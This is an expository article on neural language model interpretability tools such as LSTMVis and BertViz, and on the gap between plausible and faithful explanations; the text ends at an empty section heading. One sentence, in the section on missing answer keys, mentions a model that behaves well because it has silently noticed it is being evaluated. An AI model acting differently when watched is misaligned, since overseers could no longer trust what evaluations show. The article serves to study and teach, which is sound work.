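# Visualising the internals of neural language models: LSTMVis, BertViz and the problem of judging what they show

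## Hidden states, attention weights and what it means to visualise them

A neural language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. The trained model then uses the weights in a long series of calculations that turn text into predictions. LSTMVis (2016) and BertViz (2019) are tools that draw the intermediate results of these calculations next to the words that produced them, so that a person can look for patterns and guess what the model has learned. Making such drawings has proved much easier than checking whether the guesses are right. Both tools belong to interpretability, the area of machine learning research that tries to explain how trained models work.

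### From text to numbers

A fluent speaker continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. To choose "are" for the same reason, a model has to use information about "keys" after three other words have intervened. Recurrent networks and transformers do this in different ways.

Both start by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token, though a rarer word might split into two or three. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, so the example gives five vectors, x₁ to x₅. A recurrent network processes them in order and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, write the update as

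hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The new hidden state depends on the current token and the previous hidden state. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the network multiplies the token's vector and the previous hidden state by separate matrices of learned weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. It uses the same matrices at every step. Because h₅ depends on h₄, which depends on h₃, and so on, the state after "cabinet" can still hold some information about "keys". Each dimension of the hidden state is called a unit. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with a more elaborate update that helps them keep information over longer stretches of text. Engineers often stack them in layers, so each token has several hidden states.

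To predict the next word, the network computes

p(next word) = softmax(Whₜ + b)

The matrix W and the vector b turn the hidden state into one score for each word in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. If the vocabulary held only "are" with a score of 2 and "is" with a score of 0, the probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

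*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer computes a hidden state for every position at every layer instead of keeping a running state, and attention passes information between positions. At "cabinet", for example, one attention computation might assign 0.05 to "The", 0.70 to "keys", 0.05 to "to", 0.05 to "the" and 0.15 to "cabinet" itself. These numbers are the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output is an average of vectors computed from the five positions, weighted by these numbers. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own weights.

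Hidden states form a table of units by tokens, and the attention weights of each head form a table of tokens by tokens. Visualising them means showing the numbers as colours, heights or lines of varying thickness.

### From Elman's trees to interactive tools

Visualising hidden states is about as old as recurrent language networks. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words, like "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words had an arbitrary code, so nothing in the code for "cat" marked it as a noun or an animal. After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through again and recorded the hidden state at every word. He averaged the states for each word and used a clustering procedure to join the most similar averages into a tree. Verbs were on one branch and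 nouns on another. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

In a footnote to the tree, Elman reported Tony Plate's point that the averaging could be misleading. A hidden state depends heavily on the words that came before, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words. The average over all the contexts of "cat" could therefore look like the average over all the contexts of "mouse", even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman proposed clustering the individual occurrences instead, to see whether each occurrence of a word lay closer to other occurrences of that word than to anything else. Newer methods raise a similar concern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a range of them that produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

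Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) also clustered hidden states, as Elman did, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained a network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden states encoded information about the whole path taken so far through the grammar.

A tree shows which states resemble each other, but not how the state changes over the course of a sentence. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, therefore plotted that change. The network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 items, and its sentences included relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats", which poses much the same problem as the keys and the cabinet. To reduce the 70 dimensions to something he could plot, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions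 along which a set of vectors varies most. He then plotted the hidden state's position along one of these directions, word by word, for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The two lines separate at the first word, stay apart through the relative clause and meet again at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters grammatically. Elman chose the direction in this plot, the second principal component, after examining various dimensions. For embedded clauses he plotted the first and the eleventh. This is a sensible way to explore, but it also means that readers saw directions chosen because they showed a pattern.

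*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent translation network, so that each French word could depend on a different weighted mixture of all the English hidden states. Earlier systems had compressed the whole sentence into one vector. The paper shows the attention weights as a greyscale grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and cells ranging from black for a weight of 0 to white for 1. Most of the bright cells lie on the diagonal because the two languages largely share a word order. Where "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", the diagonal reverses, and "zone" lines up with "Area". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weight falls on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word after it.

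Bahdanau and colleagues picked the test sentences for three of the four grids at random, within limits on length and vocabulary, so their standard of success is a bigger concern than cherry-picking. They reported that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", but someone can have intuitions about how a person would translate a sentence without knowing how the network translated it.

Printed figures were soon too small to show all of a model's internals. BERT-Large, a transformer from 2018, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 attention patterns for every input, as Vig notes in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019). Interactive tools let people browse these internals. LSTMVis let users select a stretch of text and search a corpus for similar hidden-state patterns. In 2017, Llion Jones built a viewer for multi-head attention, which Vig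 extended into BertViz.

### What a correct drawing settles

Suppose an LSTM predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and a plot shows that one unit's value jumps at "keys" and stays high through "cabinet". A viewer might want to know three things about it.

The simplest question is what the model computed, for example whether the value of this unit was really 0.8 at "cabinet". Software can get this wrong, for instance by recording the wrong layer, but anyone with a copy of the model can recompute the number to check it.

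The high value might represent a plural subject, but the unit might also be tracking the inside of a long noun phrase, every position after the first word, or just the word "keys". The plot would look the same in each case. Only other sentences can separate these possibilities, and "The key to the cabinet" is the obvious one to try first.

The hardest thing to explain is why the model's output was "are". A unit can track the subject's number perfectly and still not affect the prediction if later computations give it no weight. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a survey by Belinkov and Glass (2018), describes an example from machine translation. Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a classifier that recovered tense from a translation model's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the model's own translations had the right tense only 79% of the time, so some of the information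 in the vectors did not reach the output. Similarly, the hidden states of Elman's 1991 network kept two successive relative clauses distinct, although the prediction task did not require this.

A correct visualisation shows what the model computed. It doesn't show what the computed values represent or whether they affect the output, which is usually what people open the tool to find out. A claim such as "this unit tracks plural subjects and makes the model write *are*" is an interpretation of the picture, and most mistakes are made at this step. The most common is to measure one quantity and make a claim about another, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes in statistical terms as an estimand/claim mismatch.

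### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should strictly separate faithfulness from plausibility, two terms already in use. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. They found that many papers never stated which of the two they were evaluating, and that some conflated them.

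A heatmap can look plausible and still misrepresent which words a model's prediction depended on. Suppose a model was trained on text with many phrases like "answers to the" and "keys to the", nearly all of them plural, and learned a crude rule of predicting "are" after any phrase containing "to the". Given "The keys to the cabinet", it correctly predicts "are". A heatmap that shades "keys" would seem right to anyone who knows English grammar, though it would be false, while most viewers would mistake an accurate heatmap, which shades "to the", for a bug. They couldn't discover their mistake from this sentence alone, because the model's prediction is correct. Changing "keys" to "key" would reveal it, because the model would still predict "are".

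An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The case is deliberately extreme, but any link between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of this effect. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome when, for example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

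Perfect faithfulness is too much to expect. An explanation that a person can understand is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure it for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. This seems right, but it makes evaluation a bigger job, because researchers can no longer reject a method over a single counterexample and have even less reason to accept one after a single success.

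### Why there is usually no answer key

In the section of their survey on visualisation, Belinkov and Glass called it valuable but wrote that evaluating its quality is "difficult and often limited to qualitative examples". They found a few exceptions, in which researchers had asked people to rate the visualisations. They said it remained to be seen how useful visualisations would be.

Researchers often show chosen examples partly because they have no reference answers for scoring a reading of a visualisation. People can score a translation system by comparing its output with good human translations. Scoring a reading the same way would require a list of the true reasons behind the model's outputs, which nobody has because the weights come from training, not from a person's design. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would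 not need it. Elman knew exactly which predictions were correct because he wrote the grammar that generated his sentences, but even that grammar did not specify how 70 hidden units ought to arrive at them.

Substitutes for the missing answer key still tend to measure plausibility. If a linguist marked the true subject of every sentence and a tool earned points for highlighting it, the false heatmap for the invented model above would get full marks. Experts' published explanations are a better standard, but still a weak one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system with human experts' accounts of what particular model components do, across six tasks, and found that those accounts could be subjective or incomplete.

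The difficulty has not lessened as models have improved. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. They add that people need interpretability tools most where no other method can check the answer, for example when developers ask whether a model behaved well because it had noticed, without writing so, that it was being evaluated.

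An interpretation can still be tested by checking its predictions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the unit that stayed high after "keys", a researcher would write down two predictions before running the model to check them: the unit's value should stay low after "The key to the cabinets", and forcing it down after "keys" should make "is" more likely.

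## Examining hidden states with LSTMVis

A researcher can see what one unit does over the course of a text by colouring each character according to the unit's value at that point. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* with LSTMs that read one character at a time. They trained some of the networks on *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux kernel, which is full of brackets, comments and indented blocks.

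Some of the pictures need almost no explanation. One unit's value starts high on each line and falls a little with every character until the line ends. Another unit is on only inside quotation marks. Others switch on inside comments or the brackets after an "if", and one gets stronger as the indentation deepens.

The LSTM's design makes this sort of behaviour possible. Besides the hidden state h, an LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell state c, and updates the two like this:

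cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. At each step the network computes f, i, o and g from the current input and the previous hidden state. The entries of f, i and o are gates, with values between 0 and 1, and g holds new values that may be added to the cell, each between −1 and 1. If a unit's entry is 1 in f and 0 in i, its cell value passes to the next step unchanged. So a unit's cell value can jump at an opening quotation mark, hold for as long as f stays near 1, and drop at the closing mark. The colours in the pictures show tanh(c), from red at −1 to blue at +1.

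It was already clear that someone could write such weights by hand, but not whether training on real text would find them. The pictures showed that it could. The quote unit held its value for about 230 characters, although training traced errors back through only 100 characters at a time. Karpathy and colleagues suspected that such units develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

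They also compared the LSTM's predictions with those of a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTM did much better on characters that depend on distant text, such as the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters. On the closing braces in the Linux code, it was only slightly better when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. The networks must therefore carry information about distant text, and the pictures suggest which units carry it. But nobody switched off the quote unit in the middle of a quotation to see whether the closing mark became less likely, so its role in the prediction remained plausible but untested.

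The paper doesn't give a count of interpretable units. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5% were interpretable, and he couldn't interpret what a large share of the rest did. The quote unit is among the clearest examples found so far, so it is a poor guide to the typical unit.

Later work suggests that looking for even a simple quantity in a single unit is often a mistake. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer from Anthropic, determines where to break lines of fixed width. It also keeps a count of characters, but the count is a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions of the hidden state, with different learned features active on different stretches, so a plot of any one unit would show only part of it. Units that track quotation marks do have a counterpart in a more recent model.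 *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers that learned Python code while most of their weights stayed at zero. In one of them, one dimension detects quotation marks, another classifies their type, and an attention head copies the type forward so that the model can close the string correctly. Unlike the training of Karpathy's LSTMs, this training method pushed the network towards small, separable parts.

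### One line per unit

Colouring text works for one unit at a time. To show all the units, researchers had usually drawn a heatmap with a row for each unit and a column for each word. Strobelt and colleagues tried this in an early prototype of LSTMVis but abandoned it. As the number of units grows, a heatmap soon becomes too tall to take in. It also uses colour to show the values, which are the most important information in the picture, and people read colour less accurately than position. Placing the units in adjacent rows encourages viewers to look for bands of neighbouring rows, although the order of the units has no meaning in the network.

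LSTMVis draws each unit as a line, with the words along the horizontal axis and the unit's value at each word as the line's height. For an LSTM, this value can come from h or c. Strobelt and colleagues call both "hidden states" and found c easier to work with. The order of the units no longer matters, but 300 units produce 300 overlapping lines, so users need a way to pick some out. In another prototype, users marked a range of heights at each word. This was laborious for longer phrases, and it kept users' attention on the lines although their ideas came from the text. In the finished tool, they select words instead and set one threshold for all the units.

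Strobelt and colleagues had also tried starting from an overview, such as a map of all the hidden states or a set of summary statistics. On large datasets, these overviews revealed little that anyone could interpret. LSTMVis users therefore start with a hunch about one phrase and move from there to the wider dataset.

### Selecting a phrase and matching it

Suppose a network with five units has read "The keys to the cabinet", and the user wants to know whether any of them respond to noun phrases. The user selects "the cabinet" and sets the threshold, ℓ, to 0.3. A unit counts as on at a word if its value there is at least ℓ, and as off otherwise. These are invented values for the two selected words and the word before them:

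| Unit | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

LSTMVis collects the units that are on at every selected word. Unit 2 turns off at "cabinet" and unit 5 is never on, which leaves the set S₁ = {1, 3, 4}.

Unit 3 was already on at "to", so it may not be specific to this phrase. To exclude units that are also on outside the phrase, the user can require units to be off at the word just before the selection, the word just after it, or both. Requiring them to be off before the selection would reduce S₁ to {1, 4}. In their demonstration, Strobelt and colleagues select "a little prince" with ℓ at 0.3, raise ℓ to 0.6, and then require the units to be off at "of" before the phrase and at the full stop after it. These changes shrink the set of highlighted lines.

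The tool then looks through a corpus for other passages where the same units are on. For a candidate passage that runs from position a to position b, it computes

S₂ = {c : hₜ,c ≥ ℓ for all a ≤ t ≤ b}

where hₜ,c is the value of unit c at position t. If the user has required units to be off before or after the selection, the same requirement applies to the candidate. LSTMVis ranks the candidates by |S₁ ∩ S₂|, the number of units that the two sets share. If two candidates tie, the one with the smaller |S₁ ∪ S₂| comes first, because it has fewer extra units on. The length of the passage serves as a further tiebreak.

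This example uses S₁ = {1, 3, 4} again, without the requirement about "to", and compares it with three candidates from elsewhere in the corpus. The units that stay on are {1, 3, 4} in "the drawer", {1, 3, 4, 5} in "a red drawer" and {1, 3} in "has sold". The first two candidates each share three units with S₁, so the size of the union breaks the tie. "The drawer" ranks first because its union with S₁ has three units, while the union for "a red drawer" has four. The union for "has sold" also has three units, but it ranks last because overlap counts first and it shares only two units with S₁.

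Now suppose the user raises ℓ to 0.6. Units 1 and 4 fall below it at "the", so S₁ shrinks to {3}. If the values in both drawer phrases were between 0.3 and 0.6, their sets are now empty. If unit 3 stayed at 0.9 throughout "has sold", that passage still shares a unit with the selection and moves from last place to first. At the lower threshold, the user would probably have concluded that the units respond to noun phrases, but the best match is now a verb phrase, even though the network and the text haven't changed.

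A real corpus often has more than a million positions, so LSTMVis scores only passages in which a minimum number of the units in S₁ are on. It shows the 50 best matches, one per row, with a heatmap of how many selected units are on at each word. Users can load their own labels for the corpus, such as parts of speech or bracket depth, and colour the matches by them. If the same colours line up across the rows, the units may represent the property that was labelled.

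### Brackets, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on data whose structure they knew. They generated strings of brackets and digits in which the brackets always match, the nesting never goes deeper than four levels, and every digit equals the current depth. Then they trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. In the plot, the hidden-state values change mostly at the brackets. When they selected an opening bracket at the fourth level and the 4 after it, several units were active throughout the selection. The tool found matches in other passages at the fourth level, of various lengths.

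Nesting depth explains these units' behaviour better than the digit 4 does, because the same pattern also appeared at an empty pair of brackets. Depth is also easy to find, since the network must keep track of it to predict the digits. The example is therefore a good check that the tool works, but only weak evidence of what users would find with it in ordinary language.

To study ordinary language, the developers of LSTMVis used an LSTM with two layers of 650 units and the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists have annotated with grammatical structure. They selected "a very marked improvement", with the units turning off at "improvement". The matching passages were all noun phrases, and they began with different words. Selecting a passage that started with "has invited" produced verb phrases. The network was trained only to predict the next word, so these results suggested that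 it had learned to separate noun phrases from verb phrases along the way.

Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis" and can only provide clues for further analysis, so they did this analysis outside the tool. They computed S₁ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the treebank, then used principal component analysis to plot the resulting on-off patterns in two dimensions. The noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups.

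The plot is much better evidence than the two searches because it covers every phrase in the annotated data, not just a couple that someone picked. But units that respond to particular words, without representing phrases, might also produce two groups, because English noun phrases often start with "the" or "a" and verb phrases hardly ever do. The plot also lacks a randomised control, which would help to show how much of the separation came from training.

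Strobelt and colleagues found the clearest single units in an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. They looked for units that follow common progressions such as I–V–vi–IV, where each numeral names a chord by its place in the scale. For each of three progressions, they show a single unit that turns on when the progression begins and off when it resolves, even when the number of chords in between varies. Single units with a clear meaning were rare in their text and biological data. The exceptions they list track quotes, brackets and commas, similar to what Karpathy's units tracked. They attribute the clearer results in music to the more regular long-term structure of the chords.

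The most practical result came from genetics. A researcher used LSTMVis to examine a network that predicted where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed that one layer used very few of its units, and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer (a layer that looks for local patterns). He used these observations when designing his next experiments. He could see from a line plot that some units were doing nothing, without having to work out what any unit represented.

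### What a list of matches leaves out

The 50 rows on the screen are the passages that most resemble the selection. If all of them are noun phrases, the user has learned that passages with this pattern tend to be noun phrases, but not how many noun phrases lack the pattern. Units that are on in a few hundred noun phrases and off in ten thousand others would also fill the screen with noun phrases.

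The user also chooses the phrase and the threshold, and can change both and try again. Someone who tries ten phrases at five thresholds has looked at 50 lists, and will pick one where the colours lined up to show in a talk. They can't test an idea on the list that they got the idea from, and the same applies to the directions that Elman chose to plot.

Another limit is that LSTMVis counts a unit as "on" only if its value is high, although a network can just as well store information as a strongly negative value. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found two units in a small LSTM that both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", one with positive values and the other with negative. In LSTMVis, a selection with a positive threshold could pick up the first unit but would miss the second.

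Strobelt and colleagues write that the plot also becomes hard to analyse as a whole above about 500 units, and each layer of their Penn Treebank network had 650. Selecting a phrase reduces the number of lines shown. The researchers also tested ways of reducing the number of dimensions automatically, but left them out of the tool because the results were no longer directly connected to the data and so were harder to interpret.

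The most serious difficulty with inspecting individual units is that it misses information spread over several of them, and this would remain a problem even in a tiny network. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes and colleagues (2017) looked for interpretable units in a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with just 15 units. They had trained it to work out sums in words, such as "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)". Two units changed sharply whenever the network needed to switch from adding to subtracting, but one of them had hardly any weight in the output layer, so its value made little direct difference to the answer. A third unit might have been marking the scope of a minus sign. Even with every unit visible at once, the researchers found it hard to draw definite conclusions, and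 they compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Hupkes and colleagues instead stated the hypothesis first and tested it on the whole hidden state. In the sum above, a network that keeps a running total should have reached 6 after "three", since 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, while one that works out the inner bracket separately should have −1. They ran many sums through the GRU and trained a simple linear model, called a diagnostic classifier, to predict one or other of these values from all 15 units together. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state contains the information, whether in one unit or spread across ten, and the accuracy measures how well. Success doesn't show that the network uses the information, as the example of tense in machine translation showed.

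These problems still matter because recurrent networks have come back in a different form. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which combines attention with Mamba layers. These layers carry a state forward from token to token, much as an LSTM does, and the paper adapts to them a newer method for recovering words from a transformer's internal vectors. Individual entries in such a state can be just as opaque as an LSTM's units. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines small models that had learned to recall pairs of items. Their raw hidden state shows no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary produces a table that closely matches the pairs in the input. Someone looking at the state one unit at a time would have had little chance of noticing this structure.

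### RNNVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

Ming and colleagues built RNNVis to deal with larger networks and with information that is spread over many units. It starts from individual words rather than from a phrase, as LSTMVis does. For each word, the tool finds every place where the word occurs in a dataset and averages the change in each unit as the network reads it. If a unit rises by 0.4 at one "never" and by 0.6 at another, its expected response to "never" is 0.5. RNNVis then groups units that respond to similar words, and words that affect similar units. It displays the groups of units as blocks of small squares and the groups of words as word clouds, with links between them, and can handle about 2,000 units. Users can also compare two networks side by side. Averaging over every "never" hides how a unit's response depends on the preceding words, although a separate view shows how the groups change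 over a particular sentence.

In one RNNVis case study, an expert examined a GRU with 50 units that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The word clouds for the two groups looked sensible, but strongly negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing, although they occurred in the data. The expert suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well, and found that the dataset had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the expert balanced the data and retrained the network, accuracy on the test set rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. The visualisation led the expert to a real fault, though counting the labels would have quickly revealed it too.

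Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) tried adding line charts like those in LSTMVis to *Seq2Seq-Vis*, their tool for translation systems, but the scientists they were working with rejected the charts as too noisy. Seq2Seq-Vis instead explains a hidden state by showing training sentences in which the model produced similar states. For example, in a network that converts dates to a standard format, the states most similar to the one after the letters "Ma" come from "May" and "March" in almost equal numbers, as they should, because the network has not yet read the letter that distinguishes the two months.

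Users can also replace a word, overwrite the attention weights or force the model to choose a different next word, and then see what happens. The paper's main example is a German sentence saying that the longest journeys begin "wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" (when it gets dark in the streets). The model left out "dark" and produced "when it gets to the streets". To find out why, the analyst checks each stage of translation in order. The neighbours of the state for "dunkel" are mostly other uses of the word, so the model seems to have encoded it properly. The attention weight on "dunkel" is high where "dark" should come next. But the model gives "to" a very slightly higher probability than "dark".

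The remaining possible cause of the error is the search. This kind of translation system keeps several partial translations and drops the less probable ones at each step. Here it dropped "dark" before the rest of the sentence made clear that it was the better choice. When the analyst clicks on "dark" to force it into the translation, the model completes the sentence correctly.

Forcing the word "dark" provides the strongest evidence in the example, because it changes one step and shows the effect. With that word in place, the model could finish the sentence. The analyst ruled out the earlier stages only by looking at them. For attention, the analyst saw a thick line between two words and took it to mean that the model was using the right one.

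## Examining attention with BertViz

The analyst who traced the missing "dark" in Seq2Seq-Vis had one row of attention weights to inspect for each translated word. A transformer produces such a row for every token in every head of every layer, so users have to choose which heads to look at before they can interpret any. BertViz has three views. One draws the weights of chosen heads as lines between words, another shows a thumbnail of every head, and the third shows the numbers used to compute a single weight.

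Vig demonstrated the tool on BERT and on GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. In BERT, a token can give weight to tokens on either side. GPT-2 generates text from left to right, so each token can give weight only to itself and earlier tokens.

### How a head computes its weights

For each token, a head multiplies the hidden state by separate matrices of learned weights to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the values are what the head then averages. If a token has the query q and can draw on n tokens, its attention weights are

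softmax(q·k₁/√d, q·k₂/√d, …, q·kₙ/√d)

Here q·k is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Each vector has d entries, and d is 64 in the models Vig used. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, and dividing by √d keeps softmax from putting almost all the weight on one token.

Suppose d is 4, the query is (1, 0, 2, −1), and there are three tokens to choose from:

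| Token | Key | Entry-by-entry product | q·k | q·k/√d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| B | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the softmax, the powers of e are about 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A's weight is 2.72/11.11.

Token C gets a weight of 0.09 even though its key is all zeros, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. The weights are also relative. Without token B, the weight on A would rise from 0.24 to 0.73, even though the query and A's key stayed the same. A thick line to a token therefore means it scored higher than the other tokens in this text, which might all have scored badly.

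### Three views for three questions

The attention-head view prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Each head has its own colour, and thicker lines mean larger attention weights. Users can select a token to see only its lines. When BERT is given two sentences at once, a filter can show only the lines that run from one sentence to the other.

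This view suits someone who already has a head in mind and wants to see which words it attends to in a particular text. For "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head links each word to the word before it. Another attends roughly evenly to the earlier words, except the first. Vig also found heads that link list items, paired brackets, or subjects and verbs. Some of these heads behaved similarly on other inputs, though Vig doesn't say how many.

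The model view helps users decide which heads to examine more closely. It arranges the thumbnails in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, and users can click any thumbnail to enlarge it. The thumbnails leave out the words, so users judge the heads by the shapes of the lines. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) describes some of the shapes in GPT-2. Horizontal stripes mean that tokens attend to themselves, and a triangle means that they all attend to the first token. Some heads in deeper layers show only a few sharp lines between particular tokens.

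The shapes that appear depend partly on the sentence. In an earlier paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) suggested that a head attends to the first token when the text lacks whatever the head responds to. A head that links pronouns to names might therefore show only a triangle for a sentence with no pronouns, and a user browsing with that sentence would overlook the head.

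The neuron view helps the user see why one token gave another so much weight. Vig uses "neuron" to mean a unit of a query or key vector. When the user selects a token, the view shows its query, every key, their entry-by-entry products, the dot products and the final weights, much like the table above. Positive values are blue and negative values are orange, with stronger colours for larger magnitudes. In the example, the user would see that token B's high weight comes entirely from the third unit.

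The units that matter are those whose products differ between tokens, and these do not always have the strongest colours. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to all three keys would raise every dot product by 1, to 3, 5 and 1, and softmax would return the same weights. The first unit would be blue for all three tokens, but the shared increase would not favour any of them.

### What Vig saw and what Vig inferred

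The paper describes one use case for each view. For the attention-head view, Vig gave the smallest version of GPT-2 two prompts, "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same text ending in "He". The model continued the first with 'said, "I'm not sure what you're talking about."' and the second with 'asked her if she ever had a heart attack.' The continuations suggest that "She" is the nurse and "He" is the doctor. Vig then displayed a head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In this head, "She" gives a lot of weight to "nurse", while "He" gives more to "doctor".

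Only the pronoun changed, so it must have caused the difference in this head's weights, rather than, for instance, the order of "doctor" and "nurse". Vig inferred that how the model works out what pronouns refer to may encode gender bias, and that the tool had identified a source of it. The pictures give much less support to this inference. The model has 144 heads, and Vig showed the one that fitted the continuations. Even if this head had given all its weight to "doctor" in both cases, the model might have written the same words. Vig and other researchers later tested gender bias in GPT-2 by intervention.

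The earlier paper concluded from the same example that the model "is heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words". The later paper sensibly omits this sentence, since the evidence was one pair of prompts. A useful next step would have been to test many pairs of occupations, in both orders, and count how often the head's weights followed the stereotype.

To demonstrate the model view, Vig looked for heads in BERT that connect two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". Heads that do this have a cross-hatched pattern in their thumbnails, and Vig gives head 0 in layer 3 as an example. The published figure shows only 24 of the model's 144 heads, but the pattern is easy to spot.

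Vig argued that such heads would be highly relevant to detecting paraphrases, because it helps to know which words the model treats as similar in the two sentences. But the copy of BERT in Vig's picture had only general training, so it was not detecting paraphrases. The two sentences also share "the", "cat", "on" and "the", so a head that links identical words could produce many of the same lines. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would be a better test, since they have the same words but different meanings. The model view made it easy to find candidate heads but did not establish what they do.

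In the third case, Vig used the neuron view to explain head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2, where a token's attention weights decline steadily with distance. Vig noticed that all the tokens except the first had very similar query vectors. In a few units, the product of query and key fell as the distance grew. Vig concluded that the weights were largely independent of the text's content and that these units were mostly responsible for the decline.

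The second conclusion follows fairly directly from the arithmetic, at least for this sentence, because the dot product is the sum of the units' products. The first needs more evidence, because similar queries mean only that the weights hardly depend on which token is attending. The keys could still depend on which words receive the attention. Vig also suggested that changing these units could make the weights decline more slowly, which might suit a scientific text better than a children's story, but did not try it.

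Vig and Belinkov devised a measure of how much a head's attention depends on the content of a sentence. They ran GPT-2 on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and calculated how far each head's weights at a given pair of positions differed from their average over all the sentences. The score ranges from 0, when the weights are identical in every sentence, to a maximum of 1. For example, if the third token divides its weight 0.9 and 0.1 between two earlier tokens in one sentence, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another, the score is 0.4. A head whose weights depend only on position scores close to 0.

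Their results show how the attention-head view can mislead. Head 11 in layer 4 agreed with grammar more than any other head. 42% of its attention connected words in a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. But it also had the lowest variability, 0.004, because it just attends to the previous token. In that corpus, a word had a 42% chance of being grammatically related to the word before it. Someone who looked at this head on a few sentences would see "fox" linked to "brown" and might well conclude that the head connects nouns to their adjectives.

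### Getting the weights out of a current model

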